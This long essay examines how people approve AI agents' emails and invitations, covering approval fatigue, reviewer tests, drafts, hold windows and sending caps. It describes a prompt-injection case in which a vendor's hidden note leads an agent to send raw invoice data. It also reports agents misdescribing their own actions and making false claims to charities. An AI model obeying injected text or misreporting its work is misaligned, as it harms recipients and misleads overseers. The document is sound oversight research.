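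Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions. Trained judgement still has an advantage over the alternatives, because an agent that reconsiders before writing to strangers will do so whether it is using a browser, a script or a tool that nobody has labelled. The agent has usually also read the old emails that show who asked for what.

Training agents to ask when a request is unclear mostly protects the user. The agent that emailed Rob Pike to thank him had a clear goal, so this training would probably not have stopped it. The agent would also have needed to treat doubt about whether a stranger wants an email as a reason not to send it.

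Developers can also discourage an agent from asking. Mozannar and colleagues wanted Magentic-UI to interrupt its user as little as possible, so they told the lead agent to do its best to finish a task with the other agents before asking for help. They chose the wording by trying the system out, because they had no clear measure of when to interrupt. Deciding when to interrupt for recipients' sake would be harder still, because a supplier who gets an unwanted invitation usually deletes it without telling the developer, whereas a user who gets too many questions complains.

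Judgement also varies between models, as it did in AI Village. An operator that relies on one model's restraint could lose that protection by switching to a cheaper model, even if every other setting stayed the same. A fixed rule in the software around the agent would still apply after the switch.

### What products do by default

Most people will probably keep whatever approval settings their product comes with, at least at first. The defaults differ, and some treat invitations more loosely than email:

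| Product | Email | Invitations |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Work | Asks before sending | Asks before creating an event |
| Google's servers for agents | Creates a draft, which a person has to send | Creates the event and notifies guests, with confirmation if Google considers the call sensitive |
| ChatGPT with connected tools | Depends partly on the tool's labels | Depends partly on the tool's labels |
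| Claude Code | Asks before each action | Asks before each action |

Mistral's *Safety and approvals* comes closest to basing approval on whether an action reaches other people. Work, Mistral's agent for office tasks, asks before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in a connected service. Even accepting an invitation requires approval. Mistral tells users to check the recipients and content before they agree, and warns that the stop button may not work once an action has reached the other service.

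Google's split between drafts and invitations is harder to justify from the recipient's side, since an invitation is a message too.

Users often loosen the defaults as they gain experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this rose to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. It advises regulators not to require approval of every action, which it thinks would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

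That advice is sensible for programming, where people can test and review code before release, and Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to supervise this way. It works less well for email, because a message may reach the wrong supplier before a manager watching the agent can step in. A manager could reasonably let an agent search and draft freely but insist on approving anything it sends.

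Mistral lets users make roughly this distinction by setting permissions separately for each function of a connected service. It suggests allowing functions that only retrieve information and keeping the others on manual approval until the user trusts them. But when Work asks for approval, the user can choose "Always allow", which permits the same function for the rest of the session. This permission applies no matter who is invited, so a manager who chooses it when the agent blocks out an hour for the dentist also approves in advance a later invitation to twelve suppliers in the same session.

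## What the approver sees and how well approval catches errors

Suppose the agent has found its twelve suppliers and is ready to invite them. The manager's screen shows a box that reads "Allow the agent to send email?" and two buttons. The manager can tell that the agent is about to use the email tool, but can't see the recipients or the message, so reading the box more carefully would not help them catch an error.

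A better box would show five things, each of which can expose a different error:

| What the box shows | Error the manager could catch |
|---|---|
| Every recipient's full address, name and company | The agent has guessed an address or picked the wrong person with the right name |
| Which people the manager has never written to | The agent has added four strangers from a trade directory |
| Whether recipients can see one another | Twelve competitors are about to learn who else is invited |
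| The full text, with the date and any attachments | The call is on the wrong day, or the message includes another supplier's prices |
| The source of each factual claim | The agent has exaggerated something or made it up |

The software has to work some of this out first. It can fetch any addresses that the call leaves out and search the manager's sent mail to mark new contacts. A line saying which recipients can see each other might have prevented the shared thread with three lawyers that a ChatGPT user complained about.

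Finding the source of each claim is harder. If the invitation mentions that the furniture maker ships 40,000 boxes a year, the software should link that number to the spreadsheet it came from, or show that the agent has no source. A reviewer of the AI Village emails would have had little reason to doubt the false claim about Heifer International from the email alone, but would probably have noticed the contradiction if the software had shown the agent's note of Heifer's refusal beside it.

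The manager also has to know what is correct to catch an error. They know the call should be on Thursday, but they may not know whether a stranger's address is right. And nothing in the approval box shows whether a supplier wants the invitation.

### Where the details come from

The software should take these details from the tool call, because an agent's description of its own work can be wrong. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people use existing agents on everyday tasks. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent said it had done and what it had done. In one travel task, the agent reported clicking 4 July as the start date, but the screen showed 9 July selected. If the manager's approval box repeated such a description, the manager could approve a Thursday meeting while the suppliers received an invitation for Tuesday.

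Even an accurate approval box can be useless if it shows a command without its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 31 of which involved approval requests of this kind. One example is a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The equivalent for email is a request to send "draft number 8841" that doesn't show the message or its recipients.

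### What senders want to check

Of the 20 students in the OpenClaw study by Pochampally and colleagues, 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview of the email to the professor. When the researchers later asked which safeguards they would like, 15 chose better previews before actions and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts.

Participants were less concerned about the agent searching a folder for a tuition deadline. Pochampally and colleagues describe them as wanting no interruption during that task, but on average participants rated their desire for approval near the middle of the scale. They still wanted approval much more for email, and the difference was statistically significant.

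The researchers use the term "delegation regret" for how the students felt about the email, which was competent but sent without their approval. The researchers suggest letting users set rules by type of action, such as having the agent always ask before sending an email but never before searching files.

The study is limited because everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email always second, and because the students were reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sent messages without a preview. They might have wanted approval less from an agent that had shown them its drafts. Students who want a preview also may not read it carefully the hundredth time.

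### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts, becoming less careful, and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. An agent that treats repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust could therefore be relying on approvals its user gave out of fatigue.

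*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which both sell agents, identified approval fatigue as a core weakness of asking for approval of each action. It also cites work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attackers deliberately wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

A reviewer who is asked for approval more often can catch fewer errors, because of fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be less safe. The paper bases this on a model of a tiring reviewer rather than an experiment on people, but in an Anthropic test described below, people did catch fewer dangerous requests later in a session.

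### Why the acceptance rate says little

The most widely available figure on approval is the approval rate. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its programming agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. The rate had risen to 97% by August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks most of the requests were probably safe, but that such a high rate suggests many people were clicking by reflex.

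A high acceptance rate doesn't show whether reviewers read an agent's proposals, because those who do and those who don't can have nearly the same rate. Suppose 2% of the proposals are faulty. A reviewer who stops half of the faulty ones and 1% of the good ones accepts about 98% of all proposals, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it accepts 100%.

Very different reviewers can also have the same rate. The table shows what four of them would do with 10,000 proposals, of which 200 are faulty:

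| Reviewer | Faulty proposals stopped | Good proposals stopped | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Refuses 2% at random | 4 | 196 | 98% |
| Stops half of the faults and 1% of the rest | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Makes no mistakes | 200 | 0 | 98% |

A perfect reviewer and one who refuses at random can score the same on this measure. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because better agents, more tired users or a change in which actions require approval could all have caused it.

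Claude Code users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but a user may also reject a sound plan because they would rather do the job another way.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Measuring the share of faults a reviewer catches requires knowing which proposals are faulty. Waiting for real faults is slow. If 2% of messages are faulty, a manager who reviews ten a week would see about ten faulty ones a year, and those that got through might never be identified. An operator can instead plant errors and count how many the reviewer stops.

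Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request, using 1,053 paid testers who worked with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what, and approving the request did not run the command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

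Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. If the furniture maker's agent asked for approval of all 40 calls in each task, the invitation in its second task of the day would be the manager's 80th prompt. If the agent asked only about invitations, that invitation would be the second prompt, and at the testers' rates the manager would be more than three times as likely to catch an error in it.

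Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the company has since begun making that check the default in most of its apps. The test supported a change Anthropic wanted to make, and the testers were not risking their own code. Spotting a dangerous command also differs from spotting a wrong date in an invitation, which may be easier for a manager who knows the right date. But the 36-second check of the suppliers' invitation described earlier had to catch about 17% of faults to be worthwhile, even counting the benefit to all twelve suppliers, so it would not be worthwhile if the manager caught only 13.6%.

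#### Errors that the reviewer doesn't mind

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who did not work in the software industry each supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, calendar and travel tasks. The 18 actions in those tasks included seven that Yan had planted, which went beyond what the agent was assigned to do.

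One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. The rate varied widely between actions. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it post publicly that they were travelling.

Many participants may have thought the phone call was a good idea, so approving it was not necessarily a mistake for them. The public post would have exposed the participant, whereas the call would mostly have taken up an airport employee's time, which the participant had little reason to consider. A test of whether approval protects recipients should therefore include planted errors that matter to recipients, such as a visible guest list or an unsourced claim, as well as ones that would embarrass the sender.

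#### Effort and confidence

Reviewers' effort and confidence are poor measures of how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised agents on tasks that included hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. Yan's participants likewise reported a strong sense of control whichever approval system they used.

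#### Running such a test at work

An operator could occasionally plant a faulty invitation among real ones, provided the software discards it even if the manager approves it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting errors to notice when a user's judgement is getting worse. It also recommends that the reviewer be someone who does not benefit from approval, which would rule out the manager.

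Tests with planted errors take a while to give precise results. If a manager catches ten of twenty planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who reads nothing, but not to compare two similar designs for the approval box.

### Errors that no single step reveals

An approver can't see some errors in a single request, even one with full details. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them by copying the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor.

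The request looks fine because the user allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is the right recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. The problem is how the agent made the file several steps earlier. If the user approves one step at a time, each step can look acceptable even though together they do what the user forbade.

Hossain and colleagues designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor records the agent's actual calls and tracks which data each file came from. Before the agent sends anything, the screen shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also describes the combined effect in a sentence or two, for example that the attachment contains material from the raw rows and that sending it would pass that material to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind this description, but has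 to decide for themselves whether sending the file would break the restriction. If the details change after the review, the system should check again.

#### What the user study found

The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each volunteer one of four screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six about legitimate requests and six about requests that broke the user's restriction.

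| Screen | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, with the exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a log of all events in order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

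Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and the ledger contained the same facts, so any difference between their results comes from how those facts were arranged. After statistical adjustment, people using the ledger approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden requests than those using the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger may have helped, but 20 people per screen were too few to establish that it did.

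The ledger did not help people catch faults that depended on a chain of steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with either screen. A short statement may leave out too much when data has passed through several files.

Approvers took 17 seconds longer to read the ledger than the short description, which costs about 23 cents at $50 an hour. With the earlier figures for the twelve suppliers, the extra faults approvers caught with the ledger would save the manager 12 cents and everyone together 90 cents. A manager who considered only their own time would therefore choose the short description, even though the ledger would save more overall than it costs.

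#### When faults are rare

Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, a far higher rate than would be acceptable in a real agent. If only 20 of 1,000 requests were forbidden and reviewers behaved as they did with the ledger, they would stop 15 of the 20, along with 139 legitimate requests. Few reviewers would keep refusing about nine good requests for every bad one. They would probably become more lenient, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

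### The risk in summaries

A summary saves the reviewer work only if they rely on it, so an error in it can mislead them. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong statement could make people trust the system when they should check it. They want each claim linked to its evidence and any gap in the record shown as a gap. They did not test wrong summaries, because the statements their participants saw were correct by design.

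In practice, the monitor would sometimes make mistakes. In a separate test without human reviewers, it detected 107 of 120 violations and raised five false alarms in 120 legitimate cases. It found 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, but only 51 when it had access to just part of what the agent had done. Its access could easily be limited in this way in an office where the agent uses several companies' services.

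Clearer presentation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, the Microsoft agent described earlier. In the first, people used its ordinary list of steps and summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer.

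The researchers then designed a screen that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy hardly improved. People who missed an error with the new screen were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old screen. The groups were small, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. A summary such as "I researched packaging firms, checked your calendar and prepared an invitation" encourages the same mistake, because it describes sensible work and would be equally true if the invitation had the wrong date. A line giving the date, the number of recipients and how many of them are strangers is easier to check.

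### Approving a plan, an action or a batch

An operator can ask the manager to approve the agent's plan before it starts, each action as it comes up, or a group of finished messages together. These options suit different errors:

| What the manager approves | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The whole plan | A wrong goal, or a decision to contact strangers at all | Addresses, dates and claims that the agent fills in later |
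| Each action | A wrong detail in that action | What several actions add up to, and errors made after the manager gets tired |
| A batch of messages | Duplicates, a wrong list, or a fault repeated in every message | A fault in one message that the manager doesn't open |

#### The whole plan

People can read a plan quickly, but they are bad at spotting flaws in a plausible one. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as changing money and booking a flight. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each step during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

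Three of the six original plans had flaws. On those tasks, participants correctly judged whether to trust the plan in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and the group. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement. Letting participants edit the plans helped with one flawed plan, which had combined two currency transactions into one step, but made all three good plans worse on average.

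Even with a correct plan for a trip to Japan, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants got the right result in 3% to 6% of cases when they could not intervene while it worked, and in 22% to 23% when they could. Checking the steps helped more consistently than editing the plan, though the benefit varied across tasks. Doing both was also more mentally demanding.

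The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and a current one would make far fewer of these mistakes. But better models probably also write more convincing plans, and a plan can't show details that haven't been decided yet. "Find packaging suppliers, choose a time and invite them" could lead to a good invitation or a terrible one. The manager could use the plan to rule out strangers before the agent searches the directory, but would still need to see the invitation.

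#### Each action, or every few

A manager who is asked to approve every action has the most chances to catch an error, but is also more likely to stop reading the requests. Zhou and colleagues worked out when a user should check a long task to finish it correctly in the least time. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time therefore completes ten steps without an error only about 35% of the time.

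When the user finds an error, they have to search back to the last point they checked, and the agent has to redo everything from the first mistake. A long gap between checks makes this more likely and makes it take longer, but each extra check takes time even if nothing is wrong. The model chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected total time. In one example, the agent is right 70% of the time on its first two steps and at least 85% of the time on the next three. Once the user has checked the first step, the model schedules checks after the second and third, and the agent then does the last two without a check between them.

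Zhou and colleagues tested these checkpoints with 48 people, who also did similar tasks with a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred them. The time fell by about 29% when the error came early, barely changed when it came in the middle, and rose by 4.5% when it came late.

This is a good argument for checking an email agent's list of suppliers before the agent writes twelve invitations based on it. But the model measures only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. Its checkpoints also come after the agent has carried out the steps, when an invitation would already have been sent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an email to the wrong person can do harm that their model leaves out. They suggest that future systems could require a check for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

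#### A batch of messages

If the agent writes a separate message to each supplier, the manager can review all twelve on one screen before any of them goes out. The manager might notice that two are addressed to the same firm, or that the agent promises the same order to three competitors, which wouldn't be obvious from a single message. The screen also shows the total, so a manager who would approve 400 reminders one by one at least sees how many there are.

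Approving hundreds of unread messages with one click is risky. If eight of the 400 reminders are faulty and the manager opens ten at random, the chance of seeing even one faulty reminder is about 18%. But if the fault is in wording that all 400 share, the manager will see it in the first one they open. The software should choose the sample from the whole batch, because the AI Village agents' first few emails tended to be their most accurate.

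Batches work best if the manager can treat recipients differently. With one calendar event for twelve guests, the manager can only accept or reject the whole invitation, while separate messages would let the manager approve some, edit others and drop the four strangers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* describes a similar choice in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which can either ask a person to confirm an action or hand the action over for the person to change.

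#### Rules set in advance

A manager could also approve a whole category of messages before the agent writes any. Yan had another group of 35 participants set a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or sending information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, more than the group that had to decide on every action.

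The study can't show why, because the people with rules saw only the actions they had marked "ask", and some of them joined after the random assignment had ended. The rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9, but they did not reliably reduce the total time spent setting rules and approving actions.

Yan suggests narrower rules based on what people repeatedly approve. After the manager has approved several messages to the same supplier, the software could offer to send that supplier future messages without asking, while still asking about anyone new. The manager could then concentrate on messages to strangers, but an existing supplier might receive any number of reminders that nobody had checked.

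## Drafts, delays, sending limits and corrections

A manager who has stopped reading approval requests will approve a bad invitation along with the good ones. To rely less on that approval, operators can restrict the agent to writing drafts, delay its messages, limit whom it contacts and how often, and correct mistakes afterwards.

### Drafts that a person sends

In draft-only operation, the agent writes and saves a message, which goes out only if a manager opens it and presses send. The manager sees the message in their own mail program, with the addresses at the top.

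Checking drafts takes little time when there are few messages. If writing an email takes five minutes and checking a draft takes 36 seconds, the agent still saves the manager almost four and a half minutes per email.

With many messages, the extra work protects recipients. The manager expected to gain $60 from the 400 reminders described earlier, and could have approved them all with one click. If each reminder is a separate draft that takes ten seconds to open and send, the job takes 67 minutes, which costs about $56 at $50 an hour. At 11 seconds each, the manager would lose money by sending them. A few seconds of work per message can sometimes correct a conflict of interest that an approval box can't. This protection disappears if the agent puts all 400 addresses in one draft.

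Limiting an agent to writing drafts fails when people press send without reading them. Drafts can also become outdated, as when an email proposing a meeting on Thursday is still unsent on Friday. And an agent that can write drafts can usually edit them, so the text may change after the manager has read it.

#### Whether the mail service can enforce it

Google has no Gmail permission that lets software save drafts without also letting it send email. Google describes the permission for drafts as "Manage drafts and send emails", so any product that can save a draft in a user's Gmail account could also send it.

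The product therefore has to withhold the send tool. Google does this in its own Gmail connection for agents, which requires the same permission. But *Gmail MCP server*, the automation company Workato's documentation for its connector, lists a tool that sends existing drafts. The manager can't tell from Google's permission alone whether the product they are using has a send tool.

In Outlook, software with permission to read and write mail can create drafts, but Microsoft states that this "Does not include permission to send mail". If the furniture maker grants the agent only this read and write permission, Microsoft's mail interface should block the agent from sending messages, even if a malicious email has misled it. This doesn't help if the agent also controls a browser where the manager is signed in to Outlook, because it can click the send button there.

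It doesn't stop invitations either. Microsoft uses the same permission to create calendar events with and without guests, and its server sends invitations to all attendees. The software around the agent therefore has to check the guest list. OpenWork Labs' *Create an Outlook calendar event as the calling member* describes a connector that requires confirmation when the agent adds attendees.

### Holding a time before inviting anyone

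The calendar equivalent of a draft is a private hold, an event with no guests that reserves time on the manager's calendar. Google's calendar tool allows this because the guest list is optional. The agent can also mark the event private, so colleagues who can see the manager's calendar can't read the details.

In Outlook, the agent has to leave guests off the event until the manager is ready to invite them. Developers have asked Microsoft for a way to create an event with attendees and not email them, in a forum request titled *Ability to update or create an event without sending a notification email*.

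Once the manager's time is protected, the agent can ask the suppliers when they are free. Google's *Offer times to meet in a Gmail message* describes a feature that creates the meeting only after the recipient picks a time. The feature is for meetings between two people, so if the agent sent one such email to all twelve suppliers, only the first to book could join the call.

Gmail's group scheduling feature isn't ideal for meetings with strangers. According to Google's *Use Help me schedule in Gmail to easily set up a meeting* (2026), as soon as one recipient selects a time, Google sends a calendar invitation to every guest, including those outside the company. In a group of twelve suppliers, the first to respond would set the time for the other eleven.

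Some products also use "hold" for an entry placed on other people's calendars. In Microsoft's *Create a Scheduling Poll in Outlook for Windows*, the organiser can place tentative events on their own calendar while attendees vote on a time. The newer version, described in Microsoft's *Find the best meeting time for everyone with Outlook Scheduling Poll*, places holds on everyone's calendars as soon as the organiser sends the poll. Microsoft recommends offering three to five times and allows up to 15. A manager who offered five times to twelve colleagues would create 60 tentative entries on their calendars before anyone had voted.

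The furniture maker's agent would do better to hold the time privately, write to each supplier separately with two or three options, and invite only those who accept. If 7 of the 12 suppliers accept, it sends 12 proposals and 7 invitations, for a total of 19 messages instead of the 12 needed to invite everyone immediately. When nothing goes wrong, this takes more of everyone's attention. But if the manager notices that the day is wrong while the hold is still private, the agent can move it without notifying anyone. Separate proposals also give the manager a chance to reconsider putting 12 competitors on one call.

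Even if the agent only proposes a time, the four suppliers from the trade directory still get an email they didn't ask for.

### A delay before sending

A hold window delays a message, then sends it automatically unless someone cancels it in time. Gmail lets users undo a send for up to 30 seconds. How much a longer delay helps depends on how quickly people notice errors.

Suppose somebody is looking at the waiting messages and takes 10 minutes on average to notice an error. Suppose also that they are equally likely to notice it in the next minute however long they have already been looking. The time until they notice then follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution, and a window of *T* minutes catches this share of errors:

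1 − *e*^(−*T*/10)

The table also shows what happens if somebody looks at only half of the messages, or at none.

| Window | Someone looks at every message | Someone looks at half | Nobody looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5% | 2% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 63% | 32% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 48% | 0% |
| 1 hour | Nearly 100% | 50% | 0% |

If the agent writes at three in the morning, an hour's delay is no better than 30 seconds. The operator could count only working hours towards the delay, but the manager may spend those hours in meetings. The software then sends the message when the delay ends, even if nobody has looked at it, whereas a neglected draft remains unsent.

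The formula also overestimates how many errors a hold window catches, because it assumes that the person would eventually notice every error. People discover some errors only when a recipient replies, for example to say that they have never heard of the furniture maker. A hold window can't catch these errors because the recipient hasn't received the message yet.

A ten-minute window stops about 32% of all errors if the manager would notice half of them unaided. In the earlier example of the twelve suppliers, where 2% of messages are faulty and each fault costs $146 in total, the window is worth about 92 cents per invitation, of which the manager gets 13 cents. A 30-second window is worth 7 cents. These values leave out the time the manager spends looking for errors.

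A window can also reduce the number of notices. If the manager moves the meeting from Tuesday to Thursday before the invitation is sent, the agent can replace the invitation, and the suppliers get 12 notices instead of 24.

The main drawback of delaying messages is that it slows down exchanges. If the agent has to write three times to settle a date and each message waits an hour, the exchange takes three hours longer. That is tolerable when arranging next week's call, but a message telling a supplier that the manager is running ten minutes late would arrive too late to be useful.

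Google's calendar tool creates an event and notifies guests in one step, so software that delays invitations has to delay the whole call. It also has to avoid sending the invitation twice when the delay ends. Microsoft lets software attach an identifier to a new event to reduce unnecessary retries. OpenWork Labs' connector can report that the outcome of a failed call is unknown and that the agent should not try again, which is sensible when a second attempt might send a second invitation.

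### Limits on who hears from the agent

A list of permitted recipients blocks the agent from sending to any address that isn't on it. The furniture maker's list might contain the two suppliers who asked to hear about packaging and the six who already sell to it, which would keep the agent from writing to the four strangers. The list should contain full addresses, because if it permitted a whole domain such as gmail.com, the agent could write to more than a billion people.

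A list of approved recipients controls who gets a message but not what it contains. An agent could still leak a supplier's prices to a competitor if both are on the list. A list also wouldn't have stopped the unwanted resignation letter in OpenAI's test, since most people's lists would include their boss.

#### A separate rule for first contact

A fixed list of recipients is too strict for a manager who wants to find new suppliers. The operator could instead let the agent write to people who have written to the manager, and require a person to approve the first message to anyone else. After that first message, the agent should send no reminder until the recipient replies.

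The software needs to check whether the recipient has ever written to the manager. If it only checked whether the manager's account had written to the recipient, one cold email would turn a stranger into a known contact, and the agent could then send any number of reminders. The software also needs to check what the recipient wrote, because a reply that says "please stop" shouldn't count as permission.

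#### Caps on volume

A sending cap limits the damage when every other safeguard has failed. It has to count recipients rather than tool calls, because a single call can invite 400 guests to an event. With a cap of 20 outside recipients a day, the agent would need 20 days to send the 400 reminders, and the first complaints might arrive in time to spare most of the other 380 firms. If nobody complains, all 400 firms still get the reminder, but over 20 days.

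Many existing quotas serve other purposes. Google's *New: Agent tools and security updates for Google Workspace developers* (2026) introduced usage tiers for the company's agent tools to deal with abuse of its programming interfaces and large transfers of data out of customers' accounts. Google expects fewer than 1% of active developers to need more than the standard tiers. The tiers manage how much an application uses Google's services, so many applications could each stay within their quotas while writing to the same person.

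#### Why a cap per agent fails

Suppose a platform has 1,000 agents and limits each to one unsolicited email a week. If the agents picked recipients at random from 10,000 academics, each academic would get an email about every ten weeks. But similar agents tend to pick the same people. If 4% of them choose the same philosopher, he gets 40 emails that week even though every agent stayed within its limit. That is about as many as Jeff Sebo received from iLands agents.

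If *N* agents each send *c* emails and a share *s* of all those emails goes to one person, that person receives *s* × *N* × *c* emails. A cap per agent limits only *c*. The platform controls *N* only if it limits how many agents people can create, and it can't easily predict *s*.

To protect the philosopher, the platform has to keep one count for him that all its agents share. The software must check the count and reserve a place in a single step, because otherwise two agents checking at the same moment could both use the last place. The count has to include copied recipients and meeting guests, and it should treat several addresses as one person when the platform knows they belong to the same person. It also has to carry over when a user deletes one agent and creates another.

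A platform that supplies its agents' email accounts, as iLands does, can count the unsolicited emails they send to each person because the mail passes through its systems. To count emails from agents on different platforms, competing companies would have to share data that revealed something about whom their customers were contacting. Without a shared count, five platforms that each limited a recipient to three unsolicited emails a week could together send that person 15.

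The furniture maker could keep its own count of the enquiries its buyers' agents send to each supplier. If five buyers each have an agent, a supplier may get five similar enquiries in a morning, and no buyer would see more than one of them.

A per-recipient limit can also disadvantage recipients. If a supplier can receive only three unsolicited emails a week, three worthless ones may block an enquiry that the supplier would have wanted. Replies and requested messages should therefore not count towards the limit.

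### Corrections after a mistake

Reading a correction takes attention too, so it should save the recipient more than it costs to read. In the earlier example, reading a message costs a supplier $0.50 and a fault in it costs a further $10. A correction is then worth sending if it has more than a 5% chance of preventing the $10 loss.

A wrong date easily passes that test, because a supplier might otherwise join an empty call, but a clumsy sentence doesn't. An apology for writing at all usually fails too. Rob Pike, for example, would have gained little from a second email from the agent that thanked him.

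The test needs an exception for false statements about other people. A charity that believed Heifer International had endorsed the AI Village agents' tool might have lost very little, but the claim put Heifer's reputation at risk. The agents' organisers would have had good reason to send a correction to every charity that received the claim, and to tell Heifer about it.

#### What a correction should contain

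If a meeting time is wrong, the agent should update the existing event. For other errors, it should send a message with a subject line that identifies it as a correction. The message should include the error, the correct information and any action the recipient needs to take, though often none is needed. It should also disclose that an agent wrote the original and name a person who can answer questions.

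A correction shouldn't repeat confidential information, show the recipients one another's addresses or include another request for business. The sender should look for further errors before sending it, to avoid needing a second correction. But waiting also does harm if suppliers are already rearranging their week.

If an agent sends someone the wrong date, a person should send the correction, or at least read it first, because the agent may still have the wrong date in its notes.

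Some people who need to know about a mistaken email never received it. If the agent emails one supplier's prices to a competitor, the manager should ask the competitor to delete them. The manager should also tell the supplier which prices went out, when, and to whom, so that the supplier can change a bid before the competitor uses the prices to its advantage.

If a fault in an operator's product affects many customers, the operator may be the only one who can find every recipient, but recipients know only the customer whose agent contacted them. It therefore makes sense for the operator to give each customer a list of the people affected and let the customer write to them. When there is no customer, as in a company's own tests, the operator has to write to recipients itself. Anthropic privately notified each government agency involved in the unintended actions it disclosed in October 2026,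 which was enough to let the agencies check their own records. It did not name the affected organisations publicly, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

#### Finding the people affected

To send a correction to everyone affected by an error, the operator needs a log of what the agent sent. For each external action, the log should record the full tool call, the final list of recipients (including anyone on Bcc), the time, who approved it and the sources the agent used. If the manager discovers that a price in the agent's notes was wrong, the operator can search for every message that drew on those notes and make one list of recipients without duplicates.

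Log searches can cover a great deal of material. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) describes a search for tests in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Anthropic then notified all affected parties. But a log is useful only once somebody searches it, and Anthropic took ten weeks to find the false tip to the Philadelphia police. A log also can't show whether a recipient forwarded the message.

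The operator should keep the log where the agent can't change it. The manager's sent folder isn't safe enough, because software with permission to edit mail may be able to alter its copies. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announced that from 31 December 2026, software will need a higher permission, granted by an administrator, to change the subject, text or recipients of a message that is no longer a draft. Even then, an agent with ordinary permission to edit mail could delete the copy.

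### The twelve suppliers again

The agent's original invitation had the wrong day, showed competitors one another's addresses, and went to four strangers. The measures deal with these problems very differently when the operator uses only one of them:

| Measure | Wrong day | Visible guest list | Four strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hold and email drafts | The manager can fix it before anyone hears | The manager can separate the recipients | The manager decides whether to write |
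| Ten-minute hold window | Stops up to 63% of such errors if someone is looking | The same | Helps only if the manager has second thoughts |
| Limits on recipients | No effect | A limit of one outside guest per event prevents it | A first-contact rule makes the agent wait for approval |
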